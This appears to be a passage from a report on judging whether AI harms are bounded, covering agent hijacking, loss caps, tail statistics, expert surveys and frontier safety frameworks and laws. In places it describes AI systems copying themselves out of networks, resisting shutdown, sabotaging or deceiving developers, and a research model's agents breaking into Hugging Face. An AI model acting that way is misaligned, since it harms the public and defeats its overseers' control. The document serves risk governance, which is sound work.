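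Multiplying separate averages can also understate the harm when the three factors rise together. Someone who hijacks an agent can make harmful actions more likely, delay their detection and gain access to more accounts. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions in which an agent serves a customer, with about 3% of them under attack. The average loss was $1,775, but multiplying the separate averages gave $838. Attacks caused 98% of the worst 1% of losses. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration, so the simulation shows how the error arises but not how large it would be in practice.

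The paper concludes that monitoring and repair cannot limit irreversible harm, and that the only remedy is to remove an agent's ability to cause it. This depends partly on the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action, which is too strong, because a person can reject a payment before it is sent, and review blocks some irreversible transfers in the paper's first simulation. But about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still ended in an irreversible transfer, typically of about $80,000. At that rate, a company with a million sessions a year would have about 660 such transfers, and it would have none if the agent were unable to make them.

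### How caps fail

A cap on each agent's losses does not cap the total. If ten thousand agents can each lose up to $1 million, a flaw in the model they share can still cause a correlated failure that loses $10 billion. The SEC rule that Knight broke requires a limit on the whole firm as well as on each customer. A total limit for AI agents would need an organization that can see the activity of many companies at once, such as the model's developer or a payment network.

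Harm can also come through a quantity that nobody limited. An agent with a $100 spending limit can email a confidential customer list to the wrong person without spending anything. Knight limited the price of an order but not the number of orders. Similarly, an agent that needs approval for payments over $1,000 could make fifty payments of $900 without approval. Nagaraj and Lee set separate limits for financial loss, exposed data and breaches of the rules, because they see no defensible way to convert one into another.

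Caps also cost companies money when nothing is going wrong, so they are under pressure to loosen them. Xu and colleagues point out that routine human review weakens the economic case for using agents. If one company drops its approval steps and gets work done faster, its competitors may follow.

Loosening a cap is sometimes right, though. The 1988 trading halts were triggered by falls measured in points, and the first was meant for a fall of about 12%. Share prices then rose so much that a fall of 7.2% was enough to halt trading in October 1997, even though the exchange had already raised the thresholds. The exchange switched to percentages the following year. Another New York restriction took effect more than once a day on average in 1997, which is too often for an emergency limit. When a company sets a cap, it could record how large a loss it could survive, which would make it easier to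 tell a sensible change from a dangerous one.

### Can people add a cap after the event has begun?

A limit imposed after a harm has begun can work only if the harm still depends on something people control. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting its software after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. Other AI harms depend less on anything people can switch off.

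| Pathway | What people can still stop | What may be out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by an AI agent | Further payments | Money that thieves have already moved |
| Biased official decisions | New decisions under the same rule | Homes or years that people have already lost |
| Self-copying malware | Its spread to networks that disconnect in time | Data it has already destroyed |
| An AI system on its developer's computers | The system itself | Damage it has already done elsewhere |
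| An AI system that has copied itself elsewhere | Any copies that people find | Hidden copies |
| Military escalation | Their own side's next move | The other side's response |
| A seizure of power with automated forces | Foreign supplies of chips or software | Forces that already obey the new ruler |

The harm from a contagious pathogen is also hard to limit once it has started, because the pathogen spreads without further help from the attacker. People have to limit harms like these in advance, for example by restricting who can use a dangerous capability or by not publishing a model's weights.

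## What can a short and changing record say about the worst case?

People who want to limit a harm have to judge how large it could become before they have seen the worst of it. Most of their evidence comes from smaller losses of the same kind, and there are usually few of those.

### Estimating a tail from the largest losses

The standard way to estimate a tail index, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975, uses only the losses above some threshold. The analyst divides each of these losses by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm of each result, and averages the logarithms. The estimate is 1 divided by that average.

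Suppose the threshold is $1 million and five losses exceed it: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $10 million. The natural logarithm of each loss divided by the threshold averages 0.99, and the estimated tail index is the reciprocal of that average, about 1.0. If the largest loss had been $100 million, the estimate would have been 0.7.

The estimate becomes more precise only slowly as losses accumulate, because its standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 25 losses and an estimate of 1.2, the standard error is 0.24, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.7. Without a cap, the average loss is finite only if the true index is above 1, and 25 losses are too few to show whether it is. About one in 126 of these losses would exceed 1,000 times the threshold if the index were 0.7, compared with one in 126,000 if it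 were 1.7. If the estimate stayed at 1.2, it would take about 140 losses to rule out an infinite average.

An analyst can get more data by lowering the threshold, as Henderson and colleagues did when they added "cyber kittens" to the largest cyber events, but smaller losses may follow a different pattern. The interval also assumes that the tail follows a power law, that the losses are independent, and that their causes have not changed. Even a large sample may not reveal an upper limit if every loss so far has fallen well short of it.

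### When nothing has happened yet

For many of the worst AI harms, there are no losses to measure. If disasters happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). Statisticians often set the upper limit on λ at the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*T*. Four years without a disaster are therefore compatible with any rate from zero to 0.75 a year (one every 16 months). Lowering the upper limit to one a century would take 300 years without a disaster.

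Watching many places at once can help. If 100 hospitals each use an AI system for four years without a fatal error, the record covers 400 hospital-years, and the upper limit is 0.0075 errors per hospital per year. But this works only for errors that happen independently. If all the hospitals use the same model, they have only four years of evidence about a flaw that would affect them all at once.

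The calculation also assumes a constant rate. Suppose the risk is proportional to use, and use quadruples every year. If the first year counts as one unit of use, the four years contain 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 units, so the upper limit is 3/85 disasters per unit. The fifth year contains 256 units, so the same clean record is compatible with an average of about nine disasters in that year.

### Why the AI record is weaker than it looks

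A clean record is mainly evidence about the systems that produced it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest cyber range, but two later OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. A model's uses also change, and years of harmless answers to customers' questions are little evidence of what the same model will do with access to a company's bank account.

Incident databases depend heavily on press coverage, which can make the tail look heavier or thinner than it is. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to reach the newspapers, a true tail index of 1.3 will look like 1.0, because the press misses more of the small losses. If companies instead settle their largest claims in private, the tail will look too thin.

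Ruin poses a further problem because a ruined society leaves nobody to consult its records. If 1,000 isolated societies each faced a 1% risk of ruin every year, about 366 would survive a century, and historians in each surviving society would find no case of ruin in its past. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this effect the "anthropic shadow". Philosophers disagree about how much it should change people's estimates of risk. It matters less for the ruin of a single country, which people elsewhere can study.

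### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries and that war between major powers has become much rarer since 1945. He credited democracy, trade and international organisations, among other causes.

Taleb replied that the peace since 1945 could be a statistical illusion. Deaths in war have such a heavy tail that several decades without an enormous war are unsurprising even if the danger has not changed. He and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo tested this on conflicts from the past 2,000 years. Because a war cannot kill more people than are alive, they transformed the death tolls to remove that limit, estimated the tail, and transformed the results back. Their estimate of the average death toll was considerably higher than the recorded average, since even 2,000 years may not include the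 largest possible wars. They found no trend in the time between large wars.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) used a shorter but more consistent record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He estimated a tail index of about 0.5. When he simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, periods as quiet as the one since 1945 were not unusual. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. The rule for zero events also shows that 81 years without another war as deadly as the Second World War are compatible with one every 27 years.

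But failing to detect a change does not show that nothing changed. Clauset wrote that his result does not refute the proposed causes of the peace. Pinker had discussed the heavy tail in his book and did not claim that another world war was impossible. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård (2020) also examined 95 wars between states, but they modelled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest. They found evidence that wars became less deadly, most likely from about 1950. But typical wars could have become smaller without any change in the worst possible war.

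Nearly two centuries of data have not settled whether a world war is less likely now than in 1938. The answer depends largely on whether trade, democracy and the fear of nuclear weapons restrain governments, and we can't tell that from death tolls alone.

### Borrowing data from something similar

When a new system has no record, an analyst can start with the record of an older one. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) calls the result a "lookalike" distribution. For a warehouse robot guided by AI, the analyst might take the picking times of conventional robots and add a 2% chance of a much longer delay, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. As the new robot produces data, the analyst adjusts the numbers.

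Perrier applies this to an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. One simulation links the stages through correlations. The other moves the business between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure. The table gives the results, in arbitrary units of cost or time.

| Use of AI | Correlation model: chance of a total above 30 | Correlation model: average of the worst 5% | Failure-state model: chance of a total above 100 | Failure-state model: average of the worst 5% |
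|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 50 | 4% | 130 |
| Partial | 11% | 45 | 6% | 166 |
| Full | 5% | 63 | 11% | 211 |

In the correlation model, full use of AI makes large losses rarer, though the worst 5% become more severe on average. In the failure-state model, full use makes large losses both more common and more severe. The two simulations also give opposite results on whether partial use of AI makes the worst cases better or worse.

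Perrier assumes the heavy tails and presents these results as hypothetical. One of the tails does not work as Perrier intended, because the AI forecaster's rare "extreme" errors average about 3.7, which is smaller than the average size of its ordinary errors, about 8.

Data borrowed from another system are most useful when the same mechanism limits the loss in both. For example, an AI-guided robot arm can drop the same boxes as a conventional one. The warehouse can also check the borrowed estimate of its largest losses fairly quickly, because at a 2% failure rate it would see 25 failures in about 1,250 runs. This check isn't practical for national disasters, because it would mean waiting for 25 of them.

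### Scenario writers and underwriters

Analysts can also try to quantify disasters that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. The proposal is modeled on an American government exercise in which insurers estimated their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time and the wind.

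Each new scenario adds to the estimated total risk. For example, a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $50 billion loss adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, and an analyst who never imagined that event would leave that amount out. *Dark Speculation* offers a proof that analysts who do not speculate underestimate the risk. But the proof compares their estimates with those of analysts who do, rather than with the actual risk, so it would hold even if the underwriters' numbers were badly wrong.

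The paper concedes that there is no "reality check" on the cost of an event that has not happened. Its model allows for errors in the underwriters' estimates but assumes they average out to zero. If underwriters used to pricing hurricanes all misjudge AI in the same direction, more rounds will not correct them. The model also assumes the average loss is finite. In the earlier example, 25 real losses were not enough to establish that.

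Keeping writers and underwriters apart helps because a writer may be tempted to make a story dramatic, but an underwriter who did not write it can give it a probability close to zero. This protection fails if the underwriters are too anxious as well. An inflated estimate could lead a regulator to delay or ban a useful technology, especially in the early rounds, when each scenario has more influence on the total. *Dark Speculation* warns against adopting the strictest rules merely because someone has imagined the end of the world.

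Writers can also miss dangers by imagining only events similar to past ones. The paper adds that an AI system acting against its operators might deliberately choose a kind of harm they had not prepared for. The paper does not report any test of the whole process on AI risks. But a good scenario can show where someone could have stopped the disaster, even if the estimate of its probability is badly wrong.

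### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey covered 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three. Participants estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people were qualified to rate each risk.

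For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for a future in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

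The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
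| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With pragmatic efforts, only five were above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

These are not estimates of the chance of ruin. Road crashes kill more than a million people every year, so they would count as catastrophic on this scale, though the harm is bounded. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1% of world output. The experts also estimated harm over five years rather than from one event, so numerous frauds could together count as a catastrophe. The top level of the scale includes both a million deaths and a threat to humanity's existence.

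The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the future is. Asking ten times as many experts would narrow the intervals without adding any knowledge about AI. The averages can also hide disagreement. If half the experts answered 1% and the other half 41%, the average would be 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

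The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer. For some risks, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, they had few or no past cases to base a number on. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But those figures were for much larger disasters, with 800 million deaths in one case, so the gap does not show which group forecasts better.

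The 24 risks overlap, and the study did not estimate the chance that at least one will cause a catastrophe. But the expected number of risks that will cause one is the sum of their probabilities, even if the risks are correlated. Eighteen risks have at least a 10% chance and six have at least a 5% chance, so the expected number is at least 2.1. If the experts are right about business as usual, about two or more of the 24 risks should cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. Counting them would be a weak test of the experts' forecasts, since one disaster could count under several risks.

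*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's summary of the study, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be classed as "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. The 10% is an average of experts' opinions about broad categories, so the argument is weaker than it would be if someone had measured the risk. The average is still a good reason to investigate and to adopt inexpensive safeguards, but it doesn't show which harms are unbounded. The experts also answered before the AI break-ins of 2026, so their views may have changed.

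### The cost of each mistake

Someone who mistakes an unbounded harm for a bounded one will expect to learn from failures, and one of those failures may be ruin. Mistaking a bounded harm for an unbounded one also does harm, which is easier to overlook. Germany began closing its nuclear plants in 2011 and burned more fossil fuel to replace them. The economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues (2022) estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. People can still believe that avoiding a nuclear accident justified these deaths, but they need to count the deaths when making that judgment.

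Unnecessary limits on AI could similarly delay medicines or make software less secure. If the limits let only a few companies or agencies use the strongest models, they could also help those organisations entrench their power.

Suppose a restriction does 1 unit of harm, ruin would do 1,000, and the restriction would remove the risk of ruin completely. The restriction is worthwhile if that risk is greater than 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the restriction also creates a 2 in 1,000 chance of a permanent dictatorship that would be as bad as ruin. The risk of ruin would then have to be above 3 in 1,000 to justify the restriction. When both choices could lead to an irreversible loss, the size of one loss is not enough to decide between them.

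People can usually correct excessive caution if they keep testing whether it is necessary. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The work resumed under strict rules, which the American authorities relaxed within a few years as the evidence became more reassuring. A temporary limit on an AI system can be relaxed in the same way, but a permanent monopoly would be much harder to undo.

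### When should theory outweigh the record?

A record deserves more weight than a theory if it contains many events under stable conditions, as the record of road crashes does, and some of those events severely tested the limit on harm. Theory should count for more when there is a specific reason to expect the next event to be different, such as AI replacing the human labour that used to limit an attack, or a self-spreading harm having a reproduction number close to 1. Theory must also count for more when the outcome is ruin, because a society's own record could not contain it.

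The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when people give a clean record too much weight. Before its launch on 28 January 1986, shuttles had flown 24 times without a fatal accident, a record compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals. They had seen seal damage on earlier flights and could explain how the damage might get worse. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

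A theory can also show, before there is any record, that a harm is bounded. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire could not spread. They were right, but weapons scientists sometimes made serious mistakes. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the explosion.

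Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) pointed out that an estimate of a tiny risk should include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of ruin at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such calculations has a serious flaw. If the chance of ruin is 1% when the calculation is flawed, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000, or ten thousand times the calculated figure.

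Researchers can test parts of a theory about AI without risking the disaster it describes. For instance, they can check whether a model can copy itself out of a realistic but isolated network. Twenty failed attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. A single success would show that the model's clean record in ordinary use didn't prove it was unable to escape.

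## How do laws and company safety frameworks draw the line?

Lawmakers and AI companies have to decide which risks need special rules without knowing how bad the worst case could be. Some set the line at a number of deaths or an amount of financial loss, while others describe the danger in words. Large developers publish their choices in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the model capabilities that would lead the company to add stronger safeguards.

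OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework rely more on descriptions of dangerous capabilities. For example, a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's thresholds if its help with weapons would add expected harm at "severe scale".

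California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses lower figures than OpenAI does. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally set the line at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but legislators amended it to match California's. The European Union's AI Act covers "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice adds the details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply.

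| Text | Size of the gravest harm | Does reversibility count? | Must it be one event? | Examples of what is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, but a harm that people feel at once also qualifies | No | Persuasion |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3 (February 2026) | "Catastrophic" damage, with no count in the thresholds | Yes, for sabotage by AI systems | No | Fraud, biased decisions |
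| Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | "Severe scale", with no count in the thresholds | No | No | Biased decisions, concentrated power |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No | Yes | Lawful activity of the federal government |
| RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Same as SB 53 | No | Yes | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, rights or society | Yes, as one of several features to consider | No | Systems used only for military purposes |

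California's law also counts a harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs and AI only assists would probably not count, however much damage it caused. Most of the AI-related attacks in the public tracker of hacking incidents were of this kind.

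If a chatbot's mistake at the Pentagon led to a war, California's definition would probably not cover the harm, however many people died, because of the exemption for the federal government.

### Which losses do the figures catch?

The next table applies the two sets of figures to past events. It compares only the events' size, because AI played little or no part in them.

| Event | Loss | Above California's figures? | Above OpenAI's figures? | What happened afterwards |
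|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.34 billion | Yes | No | The company covered the loss |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Yes | No | Companies rebuilt their networks |
| Bhopal leak, 1984 | Several thousand dead | Yes | Yes | India survived as a country |
| Covid-19, 2020–2021 | 14.9 million dead | Yes | Yes | Most of society recovered |
| Portuguese coup, 1926 | Almost no deaths | No | No | No free elections for nearly half a century |

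Both sets of figures include losses that a large society can survive, and neither covers a political loss lasting decades. The $1 billion threshold is especially low, and the world economy has recovered from every cyberattack and software failure that exceeded it. Even $200 billion is only about 0.2% of world output.

SB 53's threshold for "catastrophic" harm is below what would be unsurvivable, but a low threshold can still be useful. The law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it makes sense to require this even for harms far too small to ruin a society.

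The figures also imply an exchange rate between lives and money. Under California's line, one death or serious injury equals $20 million. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, OpenAI's rate is $100 million per death or serious injury. A purely financial loss has to be much larger to cross OpenAI's line than California's. The higher rate fits the distinction between bounded and unbounded harms fairly well, since societies can replace money more easily than people.

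### One incident or many?

California's requirement of a single incident excludes harms that add up slowly, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections. It is also debatable what counts as one incident. Suppose a model without safeguards helped many groups carry out small attacks. Its release might count as a single incident with thousands of deaths, or each attack might count separately. In that case, none might reach 50 deaths, though some could qualify because of serious injuries.

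OpenAI's definition has no such requirement. The dangers it lists include more frequent chemical and biological attacks and an AI-driven increase in the volume of ordinary cyberattacks. The definition therefore counts harm that accumulates across many attacks, but it also means a model can cross OpenAI's line without making the largest possible event any larger.

### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI tests its models for a dangerous capability, and prepares safeguards in advance, if the risk meets five conditions. It calls these capabilities "tracked".

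The risk must first be **plausible**, meaning that someone can identify a chain of causes leading from the AI capability to severe harm. This excludes a general fear that powerful AI will end badly, as well as any danger nobody has thought of yet.

The risk must be **measurable**, so that tests of a model's capabilities closely track the potential for harm. This condition is hard to meet for harms that depend more on who uses a model than on what it can do. A president who wanted to entrench power could replace disobedient officials with AI systems no more capable than those in an honest tax office, and a capability test could not distinguish the two uses.

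OpenAI requires the harm to be **severe**, which excludes harms such as a single voice-clone fraud. It does not require the harm to come from a single event, so worldwide fraud could meet this condition if AI caused enough of it.

It must be **net new**, meaning that people could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI. This excludes dangers that AI does not change. The fixed date is a sensible precaution, because comparing a model only with last year's could hide a gradual increase. If five successive models each made an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, each increase would look small, but together they would make success about 2.5 times as likely.

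Finally, it must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. This excludes slow harms that people could still correct, such as bias in a company's hiring system. This condition comes closest to testing whether society can recover, but a recoverable harm still meets it if the harm is immediate. For example, a cyberattack that stops payments for a day meets the condition even if the banks restore everything by the next morning.

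The condition may also apply too late for a slow harm. As in the earlier model of a shrinking stock of trust or skill, people may be able to recover only if they act early, so a company that waited until no remedy was feasible would start preparing after the best time to act.

### Where measurability changes the result

Three areas pass OpenAI's test: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement does no damage by itself, but OpenAI tracks it because AI research could speed up so much that human oversight could not keep up, and people might lose control of the system.

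OpenAI studies several other dangers as "research categories", without setting full thresholds for them. One is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources on its own. This is close to the form of loss of control for which nobody has identified a reliable limit. OpenAI says its account of how this ability would cause severe harm is not yet mature enough for full thresholds, but that the category could qualify later.

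Nuclear weapons are in the same group. OpenAI judges that nuclear risks are probably of "substantially greater severity", but says that nobody can fully study them without access to classified information. It also points to physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. These obstacles are a good reason to think a chatbot adds little to the danger. The lack of a public test is a weaker one, because it means only that OpenAI cannot measure the danger well.

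OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks did not meet its criteria, but it did not specify which criteria they failed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company does instead, including restricting political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

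Within the tracked areas, OpenAI has two levels. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical capability if it creates a danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High capability, and also during development for Critical capability. Like Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, these levels depend partly on whether a danger is new, not on whether it is contagious. OpenAI does give biological tests priority over chemical ones, though, because the potential harm is greater, and it uses the results for the whole biological and chemical category.

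The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. This is reasonable if the competitor's model already gives attackers everything they need. But if several companies make such changes, the total risk could rise a lot even if each company correctly judges that its own change adds little.

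### Has the rewrite appeared?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons. The company thought the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, and its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

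The break-in exposed a weakness in how OpenAI's framework decides which models to cover. The framework mainly applies to models that OpenAI plans to deploy and to models in development that OpenAI forecasts could pose a severe risk, so it gives little protection from an undeployed model if that forecast is wrong. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not due for release. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do.

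OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

OpenAI appears not to have published the new framework by early December 2026. Its list of safety announcements, *Safety*, includes new rules for its models' behaviour on 29 October but no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September under the existing framework. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

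### A second definition at the same company

OpenAI also has a separate document for complying with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks that include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore uses two thresholds, and the Preparedness Framework's is at least 200 times as high in dollars.

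The short description in OpenAI's document mentions deaths but not serious injuries, while California's law counts both. The difference would matter for an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway, which injured far more people than it killed.

This second document includes persuasion again, as "harmful manipulation", because the EU code requires developers to consider it. The category includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democracy. These harms are hard to measure, and the document sets no capability tiers for manipulation, though it sets three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

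The EU code nevertheless comes closer than the American laws to addressing whether a harm is bounded. Under the code, developers should consider how fast a harm develops, whether it could cascade, and how hard it would be to reverse. The code also mentions concentration of power as a possible risk. But two companies could assess the same model, weigh these features of a harm differently and reach opposite conclusions.

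One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI systems with wide access that could carry out sabotage and irreversibly raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. Such sabotage might kill nobody at the time, so a count of immediate deaths would miss it.

### Why count deaths and dollars?

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It also wants measurable thresholds so that it knows when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These are good reasons for a high, measurable line, but they do not explain why it should be at thousands of deaths rather than hundreds.

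Legislators also have reason to prefer numbers because companies need to know what the law requires before a court penalises them. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set a $500 million threshold for some harms but also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, mainly for reasons other than this open-ended category, which SB 53 does not include. New York Governor Kathy Hochul presented the RAISE Act as creating a common standard with California, which helps explain why the final figures in the two laws match.

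A numerical threshold draws a clear line only after the harm has happened. Before then, applying California's law means judging whether there is a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Two experts can agree that the chance of such harm is 1 in 10,000 and still disagree about whether that is material.

Numerical thresholds also miss failures that do little damage but reveal a serious danger. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. SB 53 covers some of these failures by requiring reports of certain smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and of some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Older laws can apply too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging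 Face hack*. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and says the break-in was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Sorting by cause and subject

Researchers have also classified AI risks, though usually for other purposes. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in August 2024, began with 777 risks from 43 published documents. It sorts them by cause and by subject. The classification by cause covers whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The classification by subject has seven domains, such as misinformation, misuse, and failures of AI systems. The 24 risks in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues come from the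 subdivisions of these domains.

The repository helps people find risks they might have overlooked. For example, only 10% of the original entries concerned harm before deployment, while 65% concerned harm after it. A company that noticed this imbalance might have thought harder about accidents during testing, which is when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

But neither classification separates bounded harms from unbounded ones. One subdivision covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, so it includes both a chemical attack on one building and a worldwide pandemic. Another covers centralisation of power, which could mean a dominant chip manufacturer or a dictator with an automated army.

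### Ranking by severity

Severity scales come closer to drawing this line, but their highest level often has no upper limit, as in Saeri and colleagues' survey. The highest level of the International Nuclear Event Scale, 7, also covers both the 1986 Chernobyl and 2011 Fukushima accidents, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material. Such a scale can show that an event was very bad, but not how close it came to ruin.

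The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified harms by how far they reach and whether their victims can recover. A harm can be personal, local or global, and either "endurable" or "terminal". A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal.

Bostrom's grid captures ruin better than a death toll does, because a small community can suffer a terminal loss that has little effect on the rest of the world. The grid is less useful for classifying a new danger. To place an engineered pandemic, for example, someone must first work out whether the societies it struck could recover.
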